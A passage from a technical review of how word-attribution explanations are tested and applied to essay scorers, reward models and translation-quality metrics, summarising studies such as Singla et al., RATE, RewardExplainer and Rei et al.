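A model with random weights has learned nothing about language, so a faithful method should explain it differently from a trained one. Mariotti and colleagues used their mosaics to check this. Integrated gradients averaged 0.91 on the trained sentiment model and 0.51 on a randomised copy. A method that highlighted rare words whatever the model would score the same on both. Passing this check is only a minimum requirement, because a method can respond to training and still credit the wrong words.

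This check was run on a classifier, but it is easy to apply to regressors because it requires only a number to explain and access to the weights. It is safer to compare the rankings of the attributions than their sizes, because a regressor with random weights may return nearly the same number for every text. Its attributions would then all be small and would differ from the trained model's for that reason alone.

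Another common test makes small changes to the input and measures how much the explanation changes. *BEExAI* applied this test to regressors. On the diamond data, saliency was the most stable method, changing about half as much as the others, but it had the lowest comprehensiveness. A method can be stable without scoring well on comprehensiveness, because an explanation that never changed would be perfectly stable.

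Text doesn't allow small changes of that kind, so researchers have to use rewordings or translations. Madsen and colleagues describe a test by Zaman and Belinkov that compares a model's explanations of the same text in several languages, but they object that the model may process the languages differently, in which case faithful explanations should differ too. Similarly, if replacing a word with a synonym moves an essay scorer's score by 0.4, the attributions should change too, so a stability test should use only edits that leave the score roughly unchanged. Even then, the scorer may have reached the same score in a different way.

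### When methods disagree

Different methods often rank the words of the same text differently, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Jain and Wallace (2019) and Meister and colleagues (2021) found little correlation between attention, gradients and occlusion. Some researchers have treated such disagreement as evidence that the explanations are unfaithful. Madsen and colleagues note that the comparison assumes each method is faithful to begin with, a limitation Jain and Wallace also acknowledged.

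Attribution methods can also disagree when each is correct by its own definition. For the review "not good", occlusion gives "good" an attribution of −1 and the Shapley value gives it 0, yet both accurately describe the same regression model, which predicts star ratings. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that they are faithful, since two methods that delete words can be misled by the same broken text.

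### Models altered to mislead

A company that sells a scorer may prefer that customers not find out what it rewards. Zhou and Shah cite Ghorbani and colleagues, who showed in 2019 that many explanations are easy to manipulate, and Slack and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that someone can modify a discriminatory model so that its explanations hide the discrimination.

A developer can manipulate explanations because they depend on parts of the model's behaviour that ordinary use never reveals. LIME and SHAP run the model on texts with many words missing, and the model can be altered to give innocuous outputs on such texts while keeping its old outputs on complete ones. Gradient methods use the slope of the output around a text, which can change a great deal while the outputs for real texts barely change. Neither weakness depends on the model predicting classes, so there is no reason to expect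 regression models to be safer than classifiers.

A deletion test wouldn't expose a model altered in this way, because the test uses the same incomplete texts as LIME. An auditor would do better with edits that keep the text looking like ordinary input, such as adding a fluent but irrelevant paragraph to an essay to see whether the grade rises.

### Where the rankings stand

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) was for several years the main reference on which method to choose. It compared attribution methods on three types of neural network and three datasets, averaging five properties: faithfulness in a masking test, agreement with words people had marked, how well the attributions predicted the model's confidence, consistency across models, and consistency across texts. A gradient-based method came first or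 second in all nine combinations of network type and dataset.

That average is a poor measure of faithfulness because one of its five parts is plausibility. On film reviews with BERT, random attributions averaged 0.517, ahead of Shapley values at 0.481 and occlusion at 0.323. The gradient methods' success also depended on how Atanasova and colleagues turned several hundred numbers per word into one. On one dataset, gradient times input scored 0.796 when they used the length of the vector, which discards the signs, and 0.364 when they used the mean. The confidence test doesn't apply to regressors because it compares attributions for different classes.

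Later tests on transformers contradict the general preference for gradients. Occlusion did best among the simple methods Madsen and colleagues tested, and only integrated gradients and LIME did clearly better than chance on the mosaics. The only consistent result is that signed gradient times input did badly in all three studies, with the partial exception of a synthetic reasoning task on which it beat random masking but trailed the other methods. Regressors need signed attributions, so this is a reason to prefer integrated gradients when the model's internals are available.

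The ranking of methods remains unsettled after a newer benchmark. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on a sentiment classifier. DeepLIFT did best on faithfulness, SHAP on agreement with human annotations, and integrated gradients on simplicity. DeepLIFT's lead on faithfulness is surprising because it was near chance on the mosaics and among the worst methods on the agency regressor.

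The choice of measure may explain much of this. Dhaini and colleagues used Zhao and Aletras's gentler deletion, and DeepLIFT's advantage was clearest on the measures based on it. In Zhao and Aletras's own results, DeepLIFT looked the most faithful of five methods under gentle deletion but one of the least faithful under full deletion. A top place in one benchmark is therefore not enough reason to use DeepLIFT on an essay scorer. It would be safer to test a few methods on the scorer itself, with signed deletions and a planted word whose effect is known.

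## What attribution has revealed about essay scorers and reward models

Researchers have also used attributions to find out what existing scorers reward. In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) applied integrated gradients to three essay scorers. They then edited the essays and rescored them, so several of their findings hold whether or not the attributions are correct.

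The study used the ASAP essays, which answer eight prompts, and ran its tests on 100 essays per prompt. The first scorer, SkipFlow, is a neural network meant to track how ideas connect through an essay. The second, MANN, stores sample essays for each grade and compares new essays with them. The third is a BERT scorer that pools the vectors of all tokens. All three learned by minimising squared error. Their agreement with human graders, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.76, 0.78 and 0.74 respectively. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and it penalises large disagreements most.

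Essays for Prompt 2 are letters to a newspaper about censorship in libraries. On one that scored 3 out of 6, SkipFlow's attributions fell almost entirely on the first 30 percent of the text. MANN's covered the whole essay, but function words such as "to" and "of" received more attribution than "libraries" or "shelves". For the BERT scorer, most of the attribution went to the markers that delimit the text, which are the same in every essay.

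The BERT result depends heavily on the baseline, which Singla and colleagues set to zeros. If they had kept the markers in the baseline, integrated gradients would have given all the credit to the essay's words and none to the markers, even though the scorer was the same.

### What an empty essay scores

Singla and colleagues chose zeros as the baseline because they assumed that an empty essay should score 0 under the marking scheme. They also state that the attributions add up to the essay's score, which is true only if the scorer returns 0 for the baseline. Six of the eight prompts have scales that start at 0, but prompt 1 is scored from 2 to 12 and prompt 2 from 1 to 6, so no essay on either can score 0.

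Rescaling may partly justify the assumption. An earlier version of the study, *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (Parekh, Singla and colleagues, 2020), computed attributions for SkipFlow's raw output, which the software later converts to the prompt's scale. If the raw output runs from 0 to 1, then 0 stands for the lowest grade, and the assumption becomes that the scorer gives an empty essay the lowest grade.

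Someone has to run the scorer on the baseline to find out what score it gives, because a marking scheme only describes what a teacher should do. The score is especially hard to guess for MANN, because the researchers left its memory of graded essays in place, so its score for a row of zeros depends on how it compares that row with those essays.

The essay that scored 3 on prompt 2 has a raw score of (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4. Suppose the scorer returned 0.3 for the zeros. The attributions would then add up to 0.1, or half a grade point, even though the essay is two points above the lowest grade. If the scorer returned 0.5, they would add up to −0.1, and a mediocre essay would appear to consist mostly of faults. Either set of attributions could have passed the team's completeness check, which allowed a 5 percent error.

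### Deleting and shuffling words

Singla and colleagues removed words from the essays, starting with those that had the lowest attributions. The BERT scorer's kappa stayed at or above 95 percent of its original value after a quarter of the words were removed, and the other two scorers' kappas did so after even more were removed. Parekh and colleagues found that SkipFlow needed on average only 31 percent of an essay's words to come within one point of its original score, and MANN needed 51 percent. But one point is a third of the scale on some of these prompts and a sixtieth on another.

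The attributions helped identify words that had little effect on the scores. Parekh and colleagues found that removing 20 percent of the words in this way changed MANN's scores by less than 1 percent, while in an earlier study, deleting a similar share at random lowered them by 20 percent. But on prompt 7, scored from 0 to 30, removing 60 percent of the words lowered MANN's score for 95 percent of essays, by an average of 2.4 points.

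The formula in the 2021 paper ranks words from the most positive attribution to the most negative, so the lowest-ranked words should be those that lowered the score, and removing them should raise it. But in the 2020 results for prompt 7, removing the lowest-ranked 20 percent of words raised fewer than 1 percent of scores, and it lowered 18 percent of SkipFlow's scores and 32 percent of MANN's. Either the team ranked words by the size of their attributions, ignoring their signs, or many of the negative signs were wrong.

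Singla and colleagues found that shuffling an essay's sentences changed the scores by 10 percent for SkipFlow, 2 percent for MANN and 3 percent for BERT, and about half of the changes were increases. Shuffling individual words had similar effects. For one essay, they kept only the 40 percent of words with the highest attributions and put them in random order. The three models scored the shuffled words 26, 15 and 5 out of 30, compared with 25, 16 and 4 for the original essay. They conclude that the scorers behave like bag-of-words models, which count words and ignore their order.

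They also report that shuffling sentences changed the attributions by less than 0.002 percent, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. The total of complete attributions must change by as much as the score does, and SkipFlow's scores changed by 10 percent. If SkipFlow gives credit only for an essay's opening, moving other sentences there should also change its attributions a great deal. Perhaps increases and decreases cancelled out in an average.

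Two raters with more than five years' experience in language testing compared 50 of these altered essays with the originals. For every kind of change except replacing words with similar ones, both said the score should fall, often because they could no longer understand the text. For replaced words, they said the score should fall in 78 percent of cases.

### Three added words

The same scorers could react strongly to small changes. Singla and colleagues searched for "triggers", short strings of words that move the score of almost any essay. The search starts with "the" repeated several times, uses gradients to estimate which replacement words would move the score most, and keeps the best combinations. They report that adding three words to a 350-word essay could change its score by half the scale. On prompt 5, where essays average 150 words, adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised SkipFlow's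 score for every essay, by two points out of four on average.

Triggers were less reliable for the BERT scorer. On the five prompts for which the paper gives results, three-word triggers raised the scores of 46 to 89 percent of essays, and twenty-word triggers raised 61 to 95 percent. These figures count any increase, however small. Adding three arbitrary words might raise about half of all scores, so 46 percent is weak evidence that the triggers worked. The raters thought the triggers should lower an essay's score slightly, since they changed so little of the text.

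Trigger words got about three times as much attribution as words in ordinary essays. A small network trained to detect triggers from the attributions alone was right 94 percent of the time on triggers it hadn't seen. On prompt 8 it reached 99 percent, compared with 60 percent for a similar network given BERT's embeddings instead. Detecting triggers this way requires only that they leave a recognisable pattern in the attributions, which they could do even if individual attributions were wrong.

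The study's main findings differ in how far they depend on integrated gradients:

| Finding | Evidence | Depends on the attributions being right? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores survive the loss of many words | Rescored essays | No |
| Sentence order has little effect | Rescored essays | No |
| A few added words can move the score a lot | Rescored essays | No |
| SkipFlow ignores most of an essay after its opening | Attributions | Yes |
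| BERT relies on the markers around the text | Attributions | Yes |
| Obscure words lower the score | Attributions | Yes |

Singla and colleagues saw no evidence for the common complaint that automated scoring rewards obscure vocabulary. In computer-generated nonsense essays, words like "legerdemain" and "propinquity" got negative attributions, while "celebration" got a positive one. They could have tested the complaint more directly by replacing only the obscure words with common ones and scoring the essays again. Manabe and Hagiwara saw rare words stand out in high-scoring essays from the same collection, although they used a different BERT scorer and gradient method.

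### Writing features and newer graders

Students may learn more from being told that their sentences are poorly connected than from seeing a list of highlighted words. In *Explainable Automated Essay Scoring*, Kumar and Boulanger (2020) built scorers that can be explained in such terms. From 1,592 linguistic indices, which measure things like cohesion, vocabulary variety and sentence complexity, they selected the most useful and trained neural networks to predict grades for writing style in seventh-grade essays. They then used the SHAP library to compute Shapley values, which show which features mattered for a particular essay and which ranges of values raise or lower the grade. Boulanger and Kumar (2020) did the same for grades on organisation in *SHAPed automated essay scoring*.

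These features avoid some of the problems with attributing scores to words. Every essay has a value for sentence length, so an average essay is a natural baseline and nobody has to decide what an absent feature means. Kumar and Boulanger also found that SHAP implementations up to a thousand times faster were as accurate as the slower model-agnostic one. But many of the features are likely to be correlated, and a feature such as cohesion doesn't show which sentence to revise.

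Kumar and Boulanger's scorer took writing features as its inputs. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) extends this approach to DeBERTa, a transformer that reads the essay itself. The paper trains random forests to reproduce DeBERTa's scores from writing features, then computes SHAP values for the forests. A measure of cohesion ranked first in all six analyses. The paper warns that the ranking shows which features predict the scores, not that DeBERTa computes anything like cohesion.

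Singla and colleagues' results show why the warning matters. Their BERT scorer barely responded to sentence order, but a forest trained on its scores could still rank cohesion as the most important feature, because students who write connected prose also tend to write more and choose better words. The cohesion measure in the 2026 study also includes how far the response is developed. Shuffling the sentences would be a good test because it breaks the links between neighbouring sentences without changing the length.

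Word attributions for large language models that grade essays seem rare. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) studies 25 open-weight models, but it reads and alters their internal activations instead of attributing scores to words. Mora Melanchthon, Keller and Horbach (2026), in *Through the Sentence Lens*, propose making predictions for individual sentences as an alternative to attribution.

The closest comparison is *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026), which computed Shapley values for the sentences of lesson transcripts to explain predicted ratings of teaching quality. It compared these values with reasons written by language models. Deleting the sentences that SHAP ranked highest usually changed the rating more than deleting those the language models had picked, and the result held when the same sentences were tested on other scorers. The test favours SHAP because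 SHAP also works by removing text. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a language model's fluent explanation of a grade describes how the scorer produced it.

### Rewards have no fixed zero

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, in which people choose the better of two answers to the same question. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, give the usual training objective, which treats the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

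P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Only the difference appears in the formula. A lead of 1 means a 73 percent chance of being preferred, whether the rewards are 5 and 4 or −7 and −8. Adding 100 to every reward would change nothing, and neither would adding a different constant for each question.

Attributions also divide up a difference, the one between the reward for the full text and the reward for a baseline. Any constant that depends only on the question cancels if the baseline keeps the question and blanks out only the answer, but if the baseline removes the question too, the constant is spread among the words' attributions. The safest explanations of a reward therefore compare two answers to the same question.

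### Rewriting an answer twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a reward model responds to a general attribute of an answer, such as length or helpfulness. Simply comparing the average reward of long and short answers doesn't isolate the effect of length, because long answers may also be better spelled or more accurate.

A better method is to have a language model rewrite each answer so that only the attribute changes. But language models also tidy up whatever they rewrite. Reber and colleagues demonstrate this with an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change the opening so that they no longer did. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. Comparing the two versions makes it look as if starting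 with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

RATE asks for a second rewrite that restores the attribute. This version started with a vowel again, had no typos, and also got −5.6. The comparison between the two rewrites gives an effect of 0, which is correct. In general, if y′ is the first rewrite and y″ the second, the estimate for one answer is

- R(y″) − R(y′) if the original has the attribute
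- R(y′) − R(y″) if it doesn't

and RATE averages these over the dataset.

To see why this works, suppose the reward is a sum A + B, where A depends on the attribute and B on everything the rewriter changes by accident. For an answer that has the attribute, a single rewrite measures

[A(with) + B(original)] − [A(without) + B(rewritten)]

which is the true effect plus B(original) − B(rewritten). In the example, that extra term is −2. With two rewrites, both sides contain B(rewritten), and it cancels on average.

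The proof assumes that the rewriter's accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and don't interact with the attribute. The first assumption fails if, for instance, GPT-4o adds new facts when it lengthens an answer but doesn't remove them when it shortens one. Reber and colleagues present the proof only as showing that there are conditions under which the method works.

Their tests with known answers support RATE. As they put typos into a larger share of the words in vowel reviews, the simple comparison and the single rewrite became more biased, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. In a second test, they treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and measured the effect of length, which should be about zero. RATE's estimate was again near zero, even when length was strongly correlated with positive sentiment.

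On several leading reward models, simple comparisons gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of these comparisons. Their appendix gives eight randomly chosen answers to questions from an internet forum as an example. Comparing each original with a single rewrite puts the longer version ahead by 0.019 on average, while comparing the two rewrites puts it ahead by only 0.002. In one pair, the original had no capital letters and the rewrite did, which may account for some of the difference. Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect, but they illustrate how large the correction can be.

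RATE can also go wrong when the attribute doesn't fit the text. One answer in a dialogue dataset described bouillabaisse as a great example of a seafood soup, but was labeled "negative". The first rewrite, meant to be positive, hardly changed the reward (0.100 to 0.102). The second, meant to restore the negative tone, called the soup disappointing, and the reward fell to 0.051. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gave a much larger difference than comparing the original with the positive rewrite. Reber and colleagues recommend reading samples of the rewrites for this reason.

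### Adding and removing a feature

RATE requires someone to name the attribute first. RewardExplainer, by He and colleagues, is a language model that takes two answers and generates a possible explanation of why the reward model scored one higher, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context."

To test a suggestion, another language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The suggestion passes if the first reward rises and the second falls. In one example, the question was why cattle can fly. Putting "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of the worse answer raised its reward from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the direct answer to the end of the better one lowered its reward from 7.06 to 5.75. But the first edit also added a correct answer to a text that had claimed cattle have wings,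 so its large gain may not come from directness.

He and colleagues first trained the explainer on suggestions written by GPT-4o. They then tested new suggestions in this way and trained it to prefer those that passed in both directions. The final evaluation used 300 unseen pairs of answers, with three suggestions for each. For a reward model called FsfairX, the results were:

| Source of the explanation | Passed adding | Passed removing | Passed both |
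|---|---|---|---|
| Older method with a fixed list of attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| RewardExplainer before training on test results | 45% | 42% | 32% |
| RewardExplainer after it | 65% | 59% | 48% |

The training clearly helped, and results on two other reward models were similar. But more than half of the final explanations still failed at least one test, and the tests are lenient because any change in the right direction counts as a pass. If both edits were irrelevant and each had an independent, even chance of raising or lowering the reward, an explanation would pass both tests a quarter of the time.

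Each test also uses a single rewrite, a procedure that Reber and colleagues found to be biased. Requiring success in both directions offers some protection, because a rewriter that improves every text makes the test easier to pass when adding a feature but harder when removing one. After training, the pass rate was higher for adding a feature than for removing one in eight of the nine combinations of explainer and reward model, which is consistent with a slight bias of this kind.

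The team also used the explanations to look for features that the reward models wrongly favored. They found six in a model called RM-Mistral, including padding, repeating the user's own words and sounding more certain than the content justifies. They then trained the model on pairs in which the worse answer had one of these features. Its score on a benchmark of such weaknesses rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary data instead raised it to 76.2, so only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points can be attributed to the explanations.

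### Attributions as training rewards

When developers train a chatbot with a reward model, the chatbot normally gets a single reward at the end of each answer, which doesn't show which words earned it. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, used SHAP and LIME to spread the reward over the tokens. The softmax function converts the attributions into positive shares that add up to 1, with larger attributions getting larger shares. The researchers divided part of the reward among the tokens according to these shares and gave the rest at the end of the answer. They either set the tokens' part to 80 percent by hand or let an automatic search choose it over 25 short training runs.

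On a dataset of helpful dialogue, they compared the resulting chatbots by their average reward on test questions and by how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred their answers to those of the chatbot before this training:

| How the reward was divided | Average reward | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 5.94 | 48.7% |
| By the reward model's attention | 6.24 | 51.4% |
| By SHAP | 5.91 | 54.0% |
| By LIME | 5.86 | 54.4% |
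| By SHAP and LIME, with searched proportions | 6.58 | 56.3% |
| By SHAP, LIME and attention, with searched proportions | 5.74 | 51.0% |

The gains were less consistent on a second dataset. SHAP alone reached 53.8 percent, below the 57.6 percent for a single reward at the end, while SHAP and LIME together reached 64.8 percent. Koo and colleagues attribute the poor result for all three methods combined to a search too short for so many proportions.

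Better chatbots are not evidence that the attributions were faithful. Koo and colleagues prove that spreading the reward in this way doesn't change which chatbot behaviour is optimal, because the shares add up to 1 and every complete answer therefore earns the same total as before. Random shares would have the same property. A comparison with random or equal shares would show whether the attributions helped or whether any earlier feedback would have worked as well, but the main results don't include this comparison.

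The reward's arbitrary zero is also a problem here. Suppose an answer has two tokens with attributions of +1 and −1, which softmax turns into shares of 0.88 and 0.12. Multiplying these shares by a reward of 5 gives the helpful token 4.4 and the harmful one 0.6. If the reward is −5, they get −4.4 and −0.6, so training penalizes the token that raised the reward more than the one that lowered it. Subtracting 10 from every reward would turn the first case into the second without changing which answers the reward model prefers.

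## Checking explanations of translation scores against errors marked by humans

A bilingual reader can usually point to the words that make a translation wrong, whereas nobody can list the words that determine an essay's score. Translation researchers have collected many thousands of these marked errors. Many of their automatic scorers, called metrics, are text regressors that return one number per sentence. Researchers can therefore attribute that number to individual words and check whether the highest attributions fall on the marked errors. In *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*, Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2021) reasoned that a successful scorer probably relies on translation errors, as people do, and proposed this comparison as a benchmark of plausibility.

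### The Eval4NLP competition

*The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that compared explanations of translation scores with errors marked by humans. Teams had to score machine translations without seeing a correct translation, a task called quality estimation, and give each word a number for how much it lowered the score. The organisers collected about 4,600 translations in four language pairs. Three or four annotators per language pair rated translations from 1 to 100 and highlighted the words that justified each rating, unless they thought the translation was perfect. A word counted as an error if a majority had highlighted it.

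In one example, the machine translation was "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal", but the troops were pursuing the retreating Austrians. All three annotators highlighted "withdrawal", two highlighted "Austria" and "in", and one highlighted "20" and "August". The three words that at least two annotators highlighted counted as errors.

Suppose an explanation ranks the words "withdrawal", "Austria", "20", "August", "in", and then the other five. Recall@K is the share of the errors that appear among the top K words, where K is the number of errors. Here K is three and the top three words include two of the errors, so Recall@K is 2/3. AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms, is the chance that a randomly chosen error ranks above a randomly chosen correct word. This is true of 19 of the 21 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.90. Random attributions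 average 0.5 on AUC, and on Recall@K they average the share of words that are errors, which is 0.3 in this sentence. Both measures depend only on the ranking, so an explanation can get a perfect score even if the sum of its attributions has no meaning.

These are some of the AUCs for the translated words:

| Method | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | Russian–German | German–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
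| LIME | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| SHAP, on a different scorer | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Several gradient methods combined | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Attention, scaled by the vectors it mixes | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Model trained on synthetic word labels | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

LIME did worse than chance on the two language pairs for which its scorer had no training data. The organisers suggest that the gradient methods did badly because they attributed the score to the embeddings, which contain no context. That can only be part of the reason, because the gradient passes back through all the layers that add context.

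The last model won on three of the four pairs, but its highlights aren't a post-hoc explanation, because its developers trained it to label wrong words. It found errors best on German–Chinese, yet its sentence scores correlated at only 0.29 with the human ratings. Another team's scores reached a correlation of 0.50, with an AUC of 0.63. Annotators rated most German–Chinese translations highly, which tends to lower such correlations. Even so, the example shows that a model can mark errors well without giving good scores, so accurate marks aren't evidence of how it arrived at a score.

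The annotators' agreement on which translated words were wrong ranged from 0.45 to 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even a faithful explanation of an excellent scorer would therefore differ from some of their marks.

### COMET and UniTE

Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), in *The Inside Story*, extended the test to two metrics that also take a human-written reference translation as input. COMET encodes the source sentence, the translation and the reference separately, then combines the results. UniTE can process all three together, so its attention can link a word in the translation to its counterpart. Both were trained to minimise squared error on about a million human ratings of whole translations.

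The marked errors came from experts using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which annotators mark each error and its severity. They covered news and TED talks translated from English into German, English into Russian and Chinese into English. Rei and colleagues compared four methods:

- The gradient norm is the saliency measure from earlier.
- Attention uses the model's attention weights on each token.
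- Attention times gradient scales those weights by the gradient norm of the vectors that the attention mixes.
- Embedding alignment finds the highest cosine similarity between a translated token's vector and any token in the source or reference. A token without a close match is probably an error.

The averages over the three language pairs were:

| Method | UniTE, AUC | UniTE, Recall@K | COMET, AUC | COMET, Recall@K |
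|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.606 | 0.257 | 0.582 | 0.250 |
| Attention | 0.659 | 0.342 | 0.608 | 0.268 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.693 | 0.351 | 0.669 | 0.295 |
| Embedding alignment | 0.646 | 0.309 | 0.679 | 0.352 |

The UniTE figures are for the version that reads both the source and the reference, while the COMET alignment uses only the reference. Even the best methods put only about a third of the wrong tokens in the top K. Rei and colleagues conclude that the metrics use information about individual errors, and that the best method depends on the metric's design. Attention suits UniTE because its attention runs across the sentences, while COMET compares vectors it computed separately.

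Both winning methods had won an explainability competition at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, in 2022. Rei and colleagues chose all four methods because they had worked well in earlier research on quality estimation, much of which also judged explanations by marked errors. None of the four divides the score into positive and negative contributions. The attention methods also average the five best attention heads (parallel sets of attention weights). If the researchers ranked the heads by how well they found marked errors, that gave these methods an advantage over the gradient norm.

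Embedding alignment compares vectors inside the encoder without using the score. It skips the later layers that turn those vectors into a number, and Rei and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine those layers. They also ran alignment on XLM-R, the language model underlying COMET, before any training on translation ratings. The AUC was 0.664, compared with 0.679 for COMET, so more than nine tenths of the advantage over chance was present before the model had learned to score translations. Rei and colleagues emphasise the small improvement from training, but the result also means that alignment would find many of the same errors even if COMET's score ignored them.

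### When the highlights miss an error

The experts' marks were mostly for minor errors, so Rei and colleagues also used a program to insert serious ones into correct Chinese–English translations. This produced 2,610 examples with a wrong name, a wrong number, a reversed meaning or a hallucination (inserted text with no basis in the source). In one example, a British decision that would "greatly affect" Spanish tourism became one that would "greatly benefit" it.

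Recall@K was up to nearly 30 percent higher for some of these errors than for the errors experts marked. Hallucinations were the easiest to find, which may be partly due to their length. If a hallucination makes up a third of a sentence, random attributions get a Recall@K of about 0.33, compared with 0.05 for one wrong number among 20 words.

COMET's explanations did worse than those of the UniTE versions that use a reference, and did poorly on names, numbers and reversed meanings. Rei and colleagues see this as a sign of weaknesses in COMET itself. Because COMET encodes the sentences separately, it may represent two different numbers almost identically and so fail to penalise a wrong one. They note that Amrhein and Sennrich, and Raunak and colleagues, made similar observations in 2022.

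But an unmarked error has another possible cause, which is that the explanation is wrong. Rescoring the sentence without the error separates the possibilities:

| | Explanation highlights the error | Explanation doesn't highlight it |
|---|---|---|
| The error lowers the score | Explanation and metric both respond to the error | Explanation misses something the metric used |
| The error doesn't affect the score | Explanation credits something the metric ignored | Explanation is right, and the metric has a weakness |

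Comparing highlights with human marks rewards an explanation for highlighting an error that had no effect on the score and penalises it for correctly leaving that error out. The test therefore mixes plausibility with faithfulness, unlike the deletion and planted-word tests that don't use human labels.

In one of Rei and colleagues' examples, COMET gave a German translation a low score of 0.68, although the experts had marked only one major error and the highlighted words weren't errors. Rei and colleagues describe the score as faithful to the explanation, even though the experts disagreed with it. But if highlights on errors are taken to show that a metric uses the errors, and highlights elsewhere that the metric is mistaken, no result can count against the explanation. Rewording the highlighted passages and rescoring the sentence would test whether the score depends on them.

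Mismatches can still suggest what to test. The planted errors are especially easy to test because each has a correct original, and scoring both versions shows directly whether COMET penalises a wrong number.

### Dividing a score among edits

In grammatical error correction, a program makes several edits to a learner's sentence and a metric scores the result. Goto, Vasselli and Watanabe (2024), in *Improving Explainability of Sentence-level Metrics via Edit-level Attribution for Grammatical Error Correction*, attribute the score to those edits instead of to words. They divide up

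M(corrected sentence) − M(original sentence)

where M is the metric. The original sentence is the baseline, and its score is a natural reference value, since users want to know what the corrections achieved. The method runs the metric with every possible subset of the edits applied and computes Shapley values from the results. Nobody has to decide what an absent word means, because leaving out an edit just restores what the learner wrote.

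At least 97 percent of the sentences also had ten or fewer edits, so each had at most 1,024 versions. For sentences with 10 to 15 edits, sampling 64 random orders of the edits took about a second or less, but for the IMPARA metric the sampling error was larger than the average attribution.

Six edits to one sentence lowered its IMPARA score by 0.027. The explanation assigned −0.361 to changing "u" to "you" and positive values to four of the other edits. Two other metrics, including SOME, a BERT regressor trained on human ratings, credited the change to "you". If the explanation of IMPARA's score had also credited it, as a teacher would, it would have hidden IMPARA's mistake.

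Goto and colleagues found that the signs of the attributions agreed with human reference corrections about 70 percent of the time. This figure is generous because they used whichever reference agreed best with the attributions. They stress that they aim to explain the metric's decisions, including its biases, rather than to agree with people.

The faithfulness test merges all edits whose attributions have the same sign and checks whether the merged edit's attribution equals the sum of the separate ones. Shapley values did better on this test than attributions computed by adding or removing one edit at a time. However, dividing the score change in proportion to edit length would pass perfectly while ignoring how the metric responds to each edit.

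The same approach could resolve the ambiguity about COMET. If a translator corrects a machine translation in four places, running the metric on all 16 combinations of corrections gives the Shapley value of each one. A correction that doesn't change the score in any combination has a value of zero.

### Metrics that mark errors directly

Some newer metrics output error spans, the stretches of text that are wrong, without attribution. xCOMET (Guerreiro and colleagues, 2024) predicts both spans and a score. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared such systems on 16 language pairs using a character-level F1 score, which is high only if a system marks most of the errors and little else. All the entrants used large language models. The best averaged 13.5 percent and the larger version of xCOMET 12.6 percent,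 while a second human annotator reached 47.5 percent on the 14 pairs that had one. When scores were averaged by translation instead of pooling all the characters, a different entrant came first, with 30 percent against 72 percent for the human. These figures can't be compared with the AUCs above, because F1 also depends on how much text a system marks.

xCOMET's usual mistake is to mark too little. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, found that on one English–Italian dataset it caught only 26 to 32 percent of the wrong tokens, so a translator who relied on its marks could overlook the rest. Using the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no labels gave better results. Sarti and colleagues also found that the ranking of the best methods could change with the annotator, and recommend using several sets of marks.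 That advice applies equally to tests of attributions.

In the competitions, marking error spans has largely replaced post-hoc attribution. The survey *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (2024) still listed explainable quality estimation as a separate type of shared task. The 2026 competition (WMT, 2026) has four tasks, none of which requires explaining a score: marking error spans, predicting scores, identifying error-free passages and building difficult test sets. Recent research also evaluates systems by the error spans they mark, including *Beyond Prompts* (2026) for evaluators based on language models and *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) for translated speech.

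Error spans don't necessarily explain a score. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's 2025 entries, which were two separate models. MetricX-25 is a text regressor that predicts the score, and GemSpanEval generates the spans. GemSpanEval could mark every error correctly without showing why MetricX-25 gave a translation a low score. Explaining the score still requires attributions or edits.

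When a fixed rule calculates the score from the error spans a model marks, each error's share of the score is known exactly. Under MQM, a minor error generally subtracts 1 point and a major error 5, so a translation with two minor errors and one major error scores −7, with shares of −1, −1 and −5. These shares add up to the score, but they don't explain why the model marked those words as errors.

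## How people read highlighted words

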